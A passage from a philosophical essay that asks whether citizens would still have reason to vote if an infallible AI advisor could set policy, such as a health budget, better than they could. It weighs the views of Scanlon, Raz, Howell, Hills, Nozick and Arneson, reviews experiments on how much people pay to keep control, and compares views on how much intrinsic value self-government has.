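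This response shows that AI rule would take something even from people who do not vote, but not that they would lose very much. A power someone never uses and would hardly miss is worth less to her than to a lifelong campaigner, and for some people it may be worth almost nothing. Stilz concedes that some groups are so persistently alienated that their relationship with their fellow citizens has no value for them. For them, as for the permanent minorities mentioned earlier, AI rule might even be an improvement. Lechterman is therefore right to say that the weight of the interest in non-alienation is unclear, and to expect that many people would trade non-alienation for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

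## Why would choosing for oneself matter if it never improves the result?

Most people want to choose their own clothes, friends and furniture, even if somebody else has better judgment. In *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2024) offers an explanation, first given in lectures at Oxford in 1986. He starts from the idea that it is often good for a person when what happens depends on how she responds to the alternatives she faces. He describes three kinds of value this can have, though he does not claim the list is complete. Not all of them depend on choosing well.

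### Menus, presents and furniture

A choice has instrumental value when it helps to bring about something the chooser wants. In Scanlon's example, he wants to enjoy his dinner at a restaurant, and he usually does if he orders it himself. He also calls this value predictive, because his response to the menu predicts what he will like. The prediction is less reliable if he is drunk or eager to show off his French. The value of choosing also depends on who else could choose, since at an exotic restaurant he may get a better meal if a sophisticated friend orders for him. An infallible advisor is the extreme case of such a friend. Voters cannot get a better health budget by choosing it themselves than by leaving it to the advisor, so their choice loses its instrumental value.

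Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although he notes that letting her choose would be better if the only aim were a present she would like. His choosing it shows what the occasion means to him and how well he remembers her tastes. He calls this demonstrative value. For similar reasons, he wants to pick the pictures for his own walls and write his own lectures, although an art expert or a talented graduate student might do it better. Choosing for oneself can still have demonstrative value when the advisor is infallible, because these examples already allow that someone else would choose better.

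Citizens might want their laws to show their own character in the same way. A vote to spend generously on care for the dying shows something about a country's people that the same policy imposed by an AI would not. But what a choice shows also depends on what is at stake for the people it affects. A husband who insists on picking his sick wife's medicine himself, knowing that her doctor would choose better, does not show devotion. Voters who choose a deadlier health budget to reflect their own judgment are in much the same position, and they could show more concern for patients by voting for the advised one.

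Some choices have negative demonstrative value. If a friend and a stranger applied for the same job, Scanlon might prefer not to choose between them, so that nobody could take the outcome as his judgment of their merits or of what friendship requires. Voters in a small country might feel the same about a budget that pays for one neighbor's drug and not another's. AI rule would spare them that choice, but they would still have to make it under habitual adoption.

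Choice has symbolic value when losing it would mark someone as incompetent. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even with better-informed friends at the table, to avoid showing them how little he knows about food and wine. Choosing has this value only when people generally expect competent people to make such choices for themselves. Most of the value would disappear under AI rule, because deferring to an advisor that surpasses everyone, as a chess engine does, would not mark any citizen as inferior to the others. It might return if only one country adopted AI rule, since foreigners could conclude that its people in particular were unfit to govern themselves.

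Scanlon uses these values to explain when the state may restrict people's choices for their own good. A restriction is likely to seem justified when people who make a certain choice often suffer a very serious loss, their own judgment protects them poorly against it, they would lose little demonstrative value, and the mistake is so common that the law doesn't mark any particular group as inferior. Replacing a free vote on the health budget with AI rule seems to meet every condition except perhaps the one about demonstrative value. Scanlon adds that people resent paternalism most when they disagree about whether the forbidden choice is foolish. Nobody disagrees about that here, and most of those who would die are not the voters who made the choice, so the state has a stronger case than it does for requiring drivers to wear seat belts.

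People also disagree about how much a choice is worth. Some drivers resent even a brief buzzer that reminds them to buckle up, while Scanlon considers the loss of choice trivial and would rather have the buzzer. He says that in arguments about institutions, we do not know what a choice is worth to each individual, so we rely on its "normalized value", a rough estimate for a whole category of choices. Experiments on how much people will give up to keep control might inform the estimate for voting. But we cannot set the value for everyone by how much one campaigner loves politics or how much it bores her neighbor.

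### When is it better to decide for oneself than to decide correctly?

Joseph Raz's theory of authority explicitly leaves room for decisions that people should make themselves even if they make them worse. In the "service conception", which Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, revises and defends, the job of an authority is to help people do what they already have reason to do. It has legitimate authority over a person if it meets two main conditions:

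- **Normal justification:** she would act more nearly as she has reason to act if she followed the authority's directives than if she relied on her own judgment.
- **Independence:** the matter is one on which acting as reason requires is more important than deciding for oneself.

Ordinary governments meet the normal justification condition for some people and subjects but not others. A government may know more about the safety of drugs than most people but less than an expert pharmacologist, so it may have authority on that subject over most people but not over the pharmacologist. An infallible AI would meet the condition for everyone on every subject. Raz also thinks that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, and common knowledge of the AI's infallibility makes that easy. The AI therefore seems to have authority over everyone, unless the independence condition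 prevents it.

Critics think Raz's theory of authority fits democracy badly. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the theory cannot convincingly explain the nature and source of democratic authority. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority*, argues that the normal justification condition does not capture when a democracy's authority is legitimate. If they are right, an AI could meet that condition perfectly and still have no right to rule. Raz can accept part of this, since an AI that meets it might still fail the independence condition, which leaves the question of which matters people should decide for themselves.

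A woman who married whomever an unerring matchmaker picked might be happier than she would otherwise have been, but many people would still think she had given up something more important. This example doesn't support voting, because if choosing her own husband matters more than choosing well, the majority shouldn't choose for her either. The independence condition primarily protects individuals from anyone else's authority, and an AI government could let people choose their own spouses just as a democracy does. An argument for voting has to identify matters that people should decide together, even if the AI would decide them better.

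State apologies are a good candidate for a choice that people need to make themselves, because an apology has to come from those who owe it. In 2008 the Australian parliament apologized to the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people whom earlier governments had taken from their families as children. An unerring AI might have found better words and a better date. But if it had issued the apology on its own, whether or not any Australians were sorry, the survivors would have received only a well-written text.

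In an example from Hershovitz, Aaron's grandmother is in the hospital, which gives him a reason to visit her. He visits, but only because he hopes to run into Michelle, whom he has a crush on. In Raz's terms, he has conformed to his reason without complying with it, and Hershovitz thinks his visit does not show his grandmother proper respect. An AI government can ensure that a country does whatever it has reason to do, but not that the people act for those reasons, which is most of what matters in an apology.

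Memorials, anthems and public holidays are similar, though less serious. A country's anthem is supposed to be the one its people want to sing, and a second-rate tune does little harm. The health budget differs in both respects, because the right treatment works equally well whoever decided to pay for it, and a mistake kills people. Compensation for the Australian survivors would fall in between. There may be a correct amount that the country owes them, but paying it expresses remorse only if the people or their representatives decide to pay. They could ask the advisor how much is owed and still make that decision themselves.

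### Google Morals

A voter who supports the right budget only because the advisor recommends it is a little like Aaron, since she does the right thing without acting on the reasons that make it right. Philosophers call this moral deference when the question is a moral one. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as Google Maps answers questions about streets. Many people, Howell among them, think there is something wrong with asking the app whether the pleasure of a steak justifies an animal's suffering, though hardly anyone minds relying on a phone to find a restaurant.

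Robert Howell thinks distrust cannot fully explain our unease about deferring to Google Morals, an imagined app that gives moral advice, because the unease would remain if we knew the app was reliable. He also doubts that deference threatens autonomy, since a person can freely decide to defer. He thinks the fault lies in the character of the person who defers. A generous person believes that she should give, is disposed to give, feels good about it, and has beliefs and intuitions about giving that fit together. Someone who learned from Google Morals that she ought to give might feel a selfish pang every time she gave. Her belief would be correct but isolated from the rest of her character.

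Howell allows that the risk of acting wrongly may almost always outweigh the value of working out the answer, so he does not conclude that people should stop deferring. He considers it harmless to rely on a scientist about whether an animal can suffer, somewhat troubling to ask a priest how to apply values one already holds, and more troubling to take one's basic values from the priest. Voters who already want fewer patients to die could adopt the advised health budget without taking their basic values from the advisor. They would need to do so only if the advisor recommended protecting something they saw no reason to care about.

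In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) attributes the problem to a lack of understanding. To understand why a budget is right, a voter must be able to explain why in her own words and reach the correct conclusion about a similar budget. This ability is more like knowing how to ride a bicycle than knowing a fact, so she needs practice to develop it, and being told the answer is not enough. Hills also holds that an action has moral worth only if the agent chooses it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth.

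Howell doubts that understanding is what matters most. He describes Ursula, who has no talent for explaining or even following moral arguments but reliably does and feels the right thing, and he finds her admirable. In response to Howell's own account, Hills argues that a belief acquired from someone else can fit well with a person's other beliefs, and that trusting a reliable adviser may be a first step toward a more integrated character. If Hills is right, citizens who adopt the advice year after year could come to understand the reasons for a policy after voting for it. But Howell also worries that a person who cannot see how one moral judgment bears on the next tends to make unpredictable demands of other people, which is a serious fault in somebody who helps to govern them.

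The main argument for deferring concerns the people who would suffer from one's mistakes. Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimize the risk that we act wrongly, which can require us to defer to an expert who is more likely to be right. *Moral Deference*, a summary of the argument, says that deferring can even be admirable. Enoch thinks it makes us uneasy because the emotions that usually accompany moral judgment may be missing. We want people to be moved by a patient's pain itself, and someone who defers may be moved only by the thought that helping is right.

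In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen finds the argument from risk compelling and says that refusing to defer can be reckless. This fairly describes a voter who risks other people's medical treatment to exercise her own judgment. With an infallible advisor, she would be doing more than taking a risk, because if she studied the health budget and reached a different answer from the advisor's, she would know that she had made a mistake somewhere.

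Voting for her own answer would not give her what Hills values either. Nobody can understand why a false claim is true, so she cannot understand why the worse budget has the better outcome. Her vote could have moral worth only if something other than its results made it right. Wanting to avoid moral deference therefore gives her a reason to study the advice, and perhaps to reach her own view first, but no reason to vote against it.

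Knutzen himself thinks there is a standing presumption in favor of thinking for oneself about morality, which other considerations can outweigh, though some unease may remain even when they do. He also thinks it is usually worse to keep a moral belief on someone else's word than to acquire it that way. If a friend tells you that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, you may reasonably believe her at first, but it would be disappointing if twenty years later you still had no other reason. On this view, citizens with little time to decide could adopt a budget on the advisor's word, provided they thought about the reasons afterwards.

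An advisor could help voters understand why an answer is right. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare telling someone that it is raining with pointing to the window so she can see the rain herself. They want AI moral advisors to work in the second way, mainly by asking questions, because people who only take instructions may lose the skill of moral judgment. An infallible advisor could question voters before it published an answer, but this might not work for every question, since some of its reasons might be too complex for anyone to follow.

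### Two machines that act for us

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains a thought experiment that seems closer to AI rule than Google Morals does. Nozick first describes the experience machine, which would give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He thinks we would refuse to plug in, partly because we want to do certain things and not just experience doing them. He then imagines a result machine, which would produce in the world any result its user would have produced. The results would be real, but he thinks something would still be missing. He is most disturbed that such machines live our lives for us.

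Nozick uses the result machine to argue that people want to live actively, in contact with reality, as well as to have good things happen. AI rule could be a result machine for politics, supplying the laws that citizens would have made if they had known enough. If Nozick is right, citizens have some reason to want to make those laws themselves. But his machine produces only what its user would have produced anyway, so refusing it doesn't make the results worse. The example therefore helps in choosing between habitual adoption and AI rule, which lead to the same laws, but not in deciding whether citizens should choose a worse law in order to have made it themselves.

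Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson test the trade-off between freedom and better outcomes with the God Machine, an imaginary computer from their 2012 article. It monitors everyone's thoughts and leaves people free to do almost anything, but if someone is about to commit a grave wrong, such as murder, it changes his intention without his noticing. Savulescu and Persson were answering the philosopher John Harris, who had argued that moral enhancement could take away a precious freedom to do wrong. They reply that people who would never have committed murder are as free as before, since the machine never interferes with them. They accept that the would-be murderer loses some freedom, but argue that this loss matters less than his victim's life.

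This is a good argument against treating freedom as more important than everything else. AI rule is milder than the God Machine because it changes laws and leaves people's minds alone, but it also takes more decisions away from them, because it makes every law and not just those that prevent disasters. A closer political equivalent would let citizens vote on everything and intervene only when they were about to do something terrible. Someone who rejects AI rule could accept such an arrangement, as many democrats accept courts that strike down unjust laws, but should insist that it intervene openly. If a machine secretly changed voters' minds, they would think they had made a decision that the machine had made for them.

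### Furniture for other people

The value of choosing for oneself in private life doesn't automatically carry over to politics, because a vote also helps to decide things for other people. If Scanlon picks an ugly sofa for his own apartment, hardly anyone else has to look at it, whereas a vote on the health budget helps to determine what treatment strangers can get. Scanlon takes it as given that it is very important for people to choose what they wear and whom they live with, but it would be odd to think it equally important for them to choose what their neighbors wear.

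The philosopher Richard Arneson uses this difference to argue that democracy has only instrumental value. His argument, which he develops in the essay "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004) among other places, runs roughly as follows:

1. A right to vote is a right to a share of power over other people's lives.
2. Nobody has a basic right to power over others, meaning a right that holds whatever the results.
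3. People may have such power only if giving it to them serves the rights of everyone affected at least as well as any alternative would.
4. Citizens therefore have a right to vote only if democracy produces results at least as good as any alternative.

Parents have a great deal of power over their children because children usually do best that way, and a court can take that power away from dangerous parents. A father's enjoyment of making the decisions is not a reason to leave him in charge. John Stuart Mill held a similar view of the vote, calling it a trust that voters must use for the public good and not as they please.

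If Arneson is right, voters with an infallible advisor have no right to choose the deadlier health budget, no matter how much that choice would show about them. But his argument does not count against citizens habitually adopting the AI's advice, since if they always vote for the best budget, they serve everyone's rights as well as the AI would. His argument then favors neither arrangement, so even a small intrinsic value could decide between them.

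One might object that ordinary private rights also give people power over others. A woman who turns down a marriage proposal may hurt the man deeply, and she does not have to show that her refusal has the best results. Arneson can plausibly answer that she is only declining to share her own life, while voters give other people orders that the police will enforce.

A better reply is to question whether voting should be described as power over others. Suppose four friends own a house with one living room. None of them can choose a sofa just for herself, because they will all use it. A decorator offers to choose for them and would certainly choose better. Surely they may refuse. Each friend has a claim to a say because it is her living room too, and she influences the other three because they share the room, not because she wants to run their lives. It would be strange to say that she has no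 such claim, and that the decorator should decide, because her choice affects her friends.

Citizens share a country in a similar way. They cannot each have their own public holidays or road network, so they can only choose such things together. The claim to take part then extends the claim to run one's own life to the areas where lives overlap. Arneson might answer that most citizens are strangers who never chose to live together. This weakens the comparison, but it also leaves each of them with no other way to have a say in a large part of her own life. The one-vote objection applies here too, since a quarter of the say over a sofa is worth more than a tiny fraction of the say over a road.

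The house example also shows a limit to this reply. Suppose the decorator discovers that the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide and that the friend who sleeps beside it will die unless they replace it. The other three would rather spend the money on the sofa. They cannot settle the matter by outvoting her, even though they own three quarters of the house, because her claim to her life does not depend on what the others want. Choosing a public holiday is like choosing the sofa, but setting the health budget is much more like deciding whether to replace the boiler.

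The four friends can still vote to replace it. Nobody is worse off if they do, so Arneson's argument gives the decorator no reason to take away their vote. Since the house is theirs, they have some reason to keep the vote.

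## Do these intuitions survive infallibility, or do people not believe in it?

Much of the case for keeping the vote rests on how people react to a hypothetical AI advisor that never errs. Their reactions are evidence about the value of self-government only if they really imagine the advisor as infallible, and people can agree to imagine this while still doubting it. For example, a voter might be told that the advisor's health budget would save 10,000 more lives a year and still want citizens to have the final say. She may value the final say for itself, or she may still think the advisor could be wrong.

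A very small doubt is enough to produce the second reaction. If she thinks there is a 1% chance each year that an AI government will make a mistake that kills two million people, she should expect AI rule to kill an average of 20,000 people a year, twice as many as the better budget saves. Refusing AI rule would then be sensible on results alone. She might also sincerely deny having any doubts, since few people can tell by introspection whether they are 99% or 100% sure.

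### Do people accept that the experience machine works?

Researchers have studied this problem with Nozick's experience machine. Philosophers long treated the refusal to plug in as strong evidence that people value contact with reality as well as pleasure. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students and asked them to explain their choices. Of the 79 who answered, 66 preferred reality. But 34% of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. A typical example of this "imaginative resistance" is worrying that the machine will malfunction, although the scenario makes clear that it works perfectly.

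Philosophers are no better at accepting a thought experiment as described. The same article reports a 2018 study by Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the laypeople, either resisted the story or read things into it. This is awkward for political philosophy because the published intuitions about perfect rulers are mostly philosophers' own.

Still, doubt about the machine cannot explain most of the refusals. If we exclude the roughly 22 students who resisted the story, 44 of the remaining 57 refused, or 77%, compared with 84% of all students. As Weijers acknowledges, people's stated reasons may not be their real ones, so the effect of doubt could be larger.

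Other features of the story mattered more. Weijers rewrote it in stages, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports the effect of each change. Removing irrelevant details raised the share who favored the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, instead of what the student would do, added 12 points. Saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine added another 12, bringing the share to about 55%. This last change was meant to remove status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, by making neither option simply the status quo.

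Felipe De Brigard had looked for the same bias by telling students they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. In one version, reality was a maximum-security prison, so the fact that only 3 of 24 chose it is weak evidence of bias. In another, reality was life as a millionaire in Monaco, and half the students still preferred the machine. Some of them may have been reluctant to lose the people they knew there. When Weijers later surveyed American adults online, 42% of 140 thought they should plug in. In a second group of 101, who were told that all their family and friends had already plugged in to machines of their own, 68% thought so. Some of the reluctance to plug in therefore came from attachment to other people rather than to reality.

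Similar confusions could easily affect intuitions about AI rule. People who grew up voting might dislike losing the vote simply because it would be a change. To check for this, we could ask people to imagine that an infallible AI has governed well for two hundred years and that someone now proposes elections, which would cause 10,000 deaths a year. Someone who would keep existing elections but not introduce new ones is probably attached to the status quo, unless she can point to another difference between the cases.

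Making a scenario easier to accept can change what it tests. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with an experience pill, the share willing to choose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill changes only how people feel and leaves them perceiving the real world, so the encyclopedia article argues that it poses a different question. Similarly, describing AI rule as a kind of automatic budgeting might increase support for it in a survey, but only because respondents would no longer be thinking about losing the vote.

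Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, raises another objection to Weijers's test: the machine in Weijers's scenario offers a much happier life than reality does, so people could value reality a good deal and still choose the machine. Rowland made the two lives equally long and equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants then said that the stranger should choose the real one. According to the encyclopedia article, the study is severely flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had a partial answer, since participants also explained their choices and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Even so, a forced choice can turn a very slight preference into a 90% majority. Rowland's result is good evidence that people prefer reality when nothing else is at stake, but it doesn't show how strong that preference is.

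This distinction also applies to politics. Habitual adoption and AI rule produce the same laws, so comparing them is like comparing Rowland's two equally happy lives, and it tests whether people value the vote at all. Comparing a free vote with AI rule is more like Weijers's test. Someone who accepts AI rule to save 10,000 lives a year may still value the vote, but less than those lives.

### Paying to choose for oneself

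No money is at stake in surveys about imaginary machines, so economists and psychologists have also tested whether people will give up money to keep control. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also estimated each person's chance of success. Given those estimates, participants who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but the actual figure was 64.9%. Overconfidence cannot explain the difference, because the 56.4% is calculated from participants' own estimates. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings from these bets.

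An earlier draft, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), explains the procedure. The 108 participants, most of them students at the University of Delaware, took a quiz of logic and reasoning questions. In the main version, they previewed each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chances before they knew they would be betting. A payment rule rewarded honest estimates. Each bet paid $20 if the answer was right. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, although their estimates implied 53.8%. When the gap was more than twenty points, nearly everyone took the likelier bet. So these people liked control but would not give up much in expected winnings for it, and some gave up expected winnings to avoid it.

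The draft also tests whether uncertainty about the partner explains the preference. Some participants knew only the partner's question, others also saw how confident the partner was, and a third group saw all of this plus the partner's score on a practice quiz and how many earlier participants had answered the question correctly. In this best-informed group, the excess of bets on oneself fell to only 0.4 percentage points, as it would if uncertainty were the cause. But the average premium per person was no smaller in that group, and a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners account for much of the difference. The group had only 26 people, so the result doesn't settle whether uncertainty explains the preference.

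Of these experiments, the one in *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) is closest to the infallible advisor because its advisor was a computer program. The researchers recruited 54 people through a University College London website and analyzed the results for 50. Participants repeatedly chose between two shapes, one of which was "better". Picking it earned them £10 in some rounds and saved them from losing £10 in others. No rule connected the shapes to the outcomes, so everyone was right half the time. Participants could then hand the choice to an algorithm. The screen showed its fee and its success rate, which ranged from 0% to 100%. They paid the fee only if the algorithm chose correctly.

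Delegating was the more profitable option in half the rounds, but participants delegated in only 29% of all rounds. They kept control in nearly half the rounds in which they should have delegated, but delegated in only about 5% of those in which they should have kept control. When they stood to gain, the expected payoff from delegating had to reach £8.15 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as to keep control. Choosing for themselves had an expected payoff of £5. An advisor that was always right and charged £2 would have left them with a certain £8, just below the £8.15 threshold.

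Participants estimated their own accuracy at 57% on average, which was slightly too high. Correcting for this reduced the premium from £3.15 to £2.50 for gains and from £4.18 to £3.53 for losses. The loss figures need some caution because they vary so much between participants that the statistical model must have put some people's indifference points above £0, which no advisor could offer in those rounds. A more concrete measure is the money participants gave up by delegating badly, about 70 pence per round.

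This correction accounts for people's beliefs about themselves but not their beliefs about the algorithm. A participant could read "100%" on the screen and take it to mean "probably quite good". She would never find out whether the algorithm had been right, because the experiment did not reveal the outcomes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that delegating may feel more uncertain than choosing, and that this may be part of why people avoid it.

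There is one piece of evidence against hidden doubt. Participants rated how well they had judged when to delegate, and the average rating was about right. People who distrusted the algorithm should have thought they were right to keep control, and so should have rated their own judgment too highly. The average participant apparently knew that keeping control was costing money. Individual ratings were less accurate, though, and an average can be right because some people guess too high and others too low.

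Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people value the right to decide without asking about their beliefs. They found the point at which a participant was just willing to hand a decision to someone else. They then had her value the two gambles she faced at that point, one from keeping the decision and one from handing it over, as plain lotteries with no decision attached. If she wanted only the money, she should have valued the two lotteries equally. Any systematic gap measures the value of the right to decide apart from its results, and they concluded that people do value it.

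These experiments make a good case that many people like deciding for themselves and will pay a modest price for it. Why they like it is less clear. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that each person wants to be the author of what happens. It cites earlier work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people were unwilling to use an algorithm that predicted far better than they did unless they could have a small effect on its prediction. A small effect offers little protection against a bad algorithm, so this finding fits a desire for authorship better than distrust. It also suggests that some people might be satisfied with very limited power over the advisor, perhaps a veto they hardly ever used.

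The same article mentions evidence that people dislike having others affect their payoffs. If the premium measures that dislike, it is a poor argument for democracy, because in an election everybody else affects what you get. Participants in these experiments also mostly paid for control over their own earnings. A person's willingness to give up £2.50 to choose her own shape doesn't show whether she would let a stranger go without an operation so that she could choose a health budget.

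Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer an explanation that would undermine the premium as evidence that choice has intrinsic value. People's own choices usually suit them better than choices others make for them, so they may have learned to find choosing itself rewarding. On this view, the wish to choose is a rule of thumb that works well in most of life but fails when the advisor is better. That would explain why the wish persists even when people know it is costing them money. But the fact that people came to value something because it was useful doesn't show that it is worthless once it stops being useful. People probably came to enjoy friendship because friends were useful, but few of us would drop a friend who stopped being useful.

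### When a machine decides well

People may react differently to moral decisions, where lives are at stake, than to judgments about which shape is better. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of this. In the first, 242 people from the United States and Canada read about a new car in which either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions. They rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings averaged 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program.

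That result could easily reflect a fear of accidents, so later studies told participants how the decision had turned out. Even when the outcome was good, people still thought it less appropriate for a machine than for a human to make medical and military decisions. They were therefore not just assuming a bad result, but they may still have thought the machine was unreliable. A drunk driver who gets everyone home safely still shouldn't have driven. To rule out doubts about reliability, participants would have to believe that the machine always decides well, not only that it did so once.

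Bigman and Gray attribute part of the aversion to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. This resembles Susienka's argument that an AI cannot appreciate what its decisions mean for people, and the objection would still apply to an infallible AI. But people were no more willing to let a machine decide when it was described as more capable of feeling. They were more willing when it was described as more expert and its advantage over human beings was especially obvious, as it would be with an advisor that everyone knows to be infallible. Some of the aversion was therefore probably doubt about competence.

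People were also more accepting when the machine only advised and a human made the final decision. This fits the intuition that habitually adopting an AI's advice is better than AI rule. But it fits equally well with people doubting that the machine is infallible, since a human with the final say can catch its mistakes.

Opinion polls, such as the 2021 survey about replacing politicians with AI, have the same difficulty. Pollsters would learn more by asking the same people first about an AI as they expect it to be and then about one that never errs. Respondents who moved from no to yes would have been objecting to mistakes. Those who still said no might be defending self-government, or might not have believed that the AI never errs.

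### Two essays against handover

Two essays from November 2026 show how hard it is to tell these two possibilities apart, even when writers explain themselves at length. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026), who writes the newsletter Tracing Woodgrains, describes a feeling he sums up as "I don't want this." He had it when he read Scott Alexander's proposal to put a godlike AI in charge, when a speaker showed slides full of sentences that Claude had obviously written, and when a friend used Claude to set a world speedrun record in the video game *Pokémon Blue*, which the friend had never run before.

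The world record is the most revealing of these examples because Claude did exactly what Zhou's friend wanted, and did it better than anyone before. If Zhou felt the same about that success as about Alexander's AI, his feeling isn't a fear of error. He says he does not want to hand over his own mind or his society's to a machine, and that the only future worth building is one in which people can perfect themselves. Both objections apply equally to an infallible AI.

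But Zhou also argues that perfect alignment is impossible. He thinks every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so nobody has a "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly the single consistent set of wishes someone would have if they knew more and thought better. A machine would then have nothing definite to carry out, and he concludes that no single force can be trusted with authority over all these wills. He adds that whoever seeks power puts their own interests first.

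If we stipulate that the advisor is infallible, the claims about trust no longer apply, but the claim about competing wills still does, because it questions whether there is anything to be infallible about. Like Innerarity's argument, it may be right about many political questions, but it is weak in the case of the health budget, since almost everyone wants not to die of a treatable illness. Zhou also says that a permanent peace between these wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject their own disempowerment. This complaint survives in part, because an infallible AI could give the losers everything they were due and they would still have no power.

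Zhou rejects Alexander's proposal even though Alexander builds benevolence into it, which suggests that Zhou would still object if he thought perfect alignment were possible. He also imagines that if people write forcefully enough about what they want, a machine given control might "hand the pen right back". He can evidently picture an AI that respects human wishes and still not want it to govern. But because he thinks perfect alignment is impossible, he may never have seriously imagined it, and he may be reacting to the flawed AI he expects rather than the one Alexander describes.

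Distrust plays a smaller part in Teslo's essay. She asks only in parentheses how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent, and her main warning is about "the futures imagined as good", in which people live comfortably but no longer decide their civilization's direction. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in those futures, even with an AI that works as intended.

Only some of her objections are about self-government. She asks where most of humanity would consent to such a regime, which a referendum could answer, at least for the generation that voted. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another once machines had taken over their work. That worry is serious but separate from self-government, because an AI could do everyone's job in a country that kept its elections, and an AI government could leave people's jobs alone. Her remaining objection is to losing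 control over the future, and it applies even if the AI makes no mistakes.

Teslo also reports that an employee of a large AI company told her rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no alternative and feared human extinction more. He accepts handover, yet he may value self-government as much as she does. People can accept AI rule out of fear or reject it out of doubt, so counting supporters and opponents is a poor way to measure how much they value the vote.

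### Removing the doubt

A good experiment would make the advisor infallible instead of asking people to imagine that it is. This is impossible for a national health budget but easy on a small scale. Suppose nine strangers have to choose between two sealed budgets, each of which pays for a fixed number of real cataract operations. A program that has read both recommends the one that pays for more. The program only has to compare two numbers, so it can't go wrong, and the participants can check this by opening the envelopes from a hundred earlier rounds.

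The experimenters should then measure how strongly participants believe the program is infallible. They could offer each participant a bet in which she wins £1 if the next recommendation is right and pays £100 if it is wrong. Anyone who is sure of the program should accept. If everyone accepts in front of the others, the program's reliability is also close to common knowledge.

The first test would compare two arrangements with the same results. Either the group sees the program's recommendation and votes, or the program's choice takes effect without a vote. Participants would say how much of their own earnings, if anything, they would pay for one or the other. Letting them answer that they would pay nothing avoids the flaw in Rowland's study. Some might worry that other voters would choose the worse budget by mistake, but that would make them less willing to pay for a vote, so doubt about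 results could not explain why they paid for one.

In the second test, the group would vote without seeing the recommendation, knowing only where each hospital was, and would pick the worse budget about half the time. Participants would decide how many operations they were willing to risk to make the choice themselves. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen have used a related method in three experiments with 841 people, who compared human and algorithmic decision-makers offering different amounts of control and different benefits. Their examples were about money and romance, whereas in this test a worse budget would harm patients outside the group, as it does when an electorate chooses one.

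Two variations would help to interpret the answers. Half the groups should start with the vote and half with the program in charge, so that any attachment to the existing arrangement would affect the two halves in opposite directions. Other groups should have a less reliable program, one that was right 80%, 95% or 99% of the time. If people paid less for the vote as the program improved, and nothing when it was perfect, they valued the vote only as protection against mistakes. If the amount stopped falling at some point above zero, the remainder would be the best available estimate of how much they value deciding for its own sake. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues varied their advisor's accuracy over the whole range, but their premium is an average, so it does not isolate the rounds in which the advisor was certain to be right.

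Such an experiment could not settle whether people are right to value the vote. As the encyclopedia article says of the experience machine, the fact that most people want something for its own sake doesn't prove that it is good. At most, its goodness may be the best explanation of why they want it, and the learned habit that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe is a competing explanation. The experimenters could test that explanation by having the same groups use the program every week for a year. A habit that is never rewarded should weaken, so participants might gradually stop paying for the vote. That could mean they had unlearned a mistake or, as Mill feared, that they had lost interest in governing themselves because they had stopped doing it.

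## How large a loss could the surviving values justify?

Even if experiments showed that people value the vote for its own sake, we would still need to know how many deaths that value could justify. The notation from the beginning supplies a rule. Citizens have reason to keep a free vote if the intrinsic value it adds is at least as great as the outcome loss:

P(free vote) − P(AI rule) ≥ O(advised policy) − O(chosen policy)

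The advisor can supply only the right-hand side. Views of democracy differ on whether and how the left-hand side changes as the loss grows, and some are much harder to believe than others.

### Four views of what self-government is worth

Arneson thinks democracy has only instrumental value, so he would give the surviving values no weight. A free vote would then not justify even one avoidable death. People who disagree with him have four main options.

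| View | Intrinsic value added by a free vote | Largest loss it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Greater than any loss | No limit |
| Priority up to a threshold | Greater than any loss below the threshold | The threshold |
| A fixed amount | The same however large the loss | That amount |
| A growing amount | Larger when more is at stake | A share of what is at stake |

Taken literally, Amodei's remark that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up self-determination expresses absolute priority. This view is hard to maintain. Suppose that during a plague, the plan voters prefer would kill half of them, while the advisor's plan would kill nobody. Hardly anyone would defend the voters' plan. Absolute priority would also rule out independent central banks, which remove interest rates from voters' control to keep prices stable.

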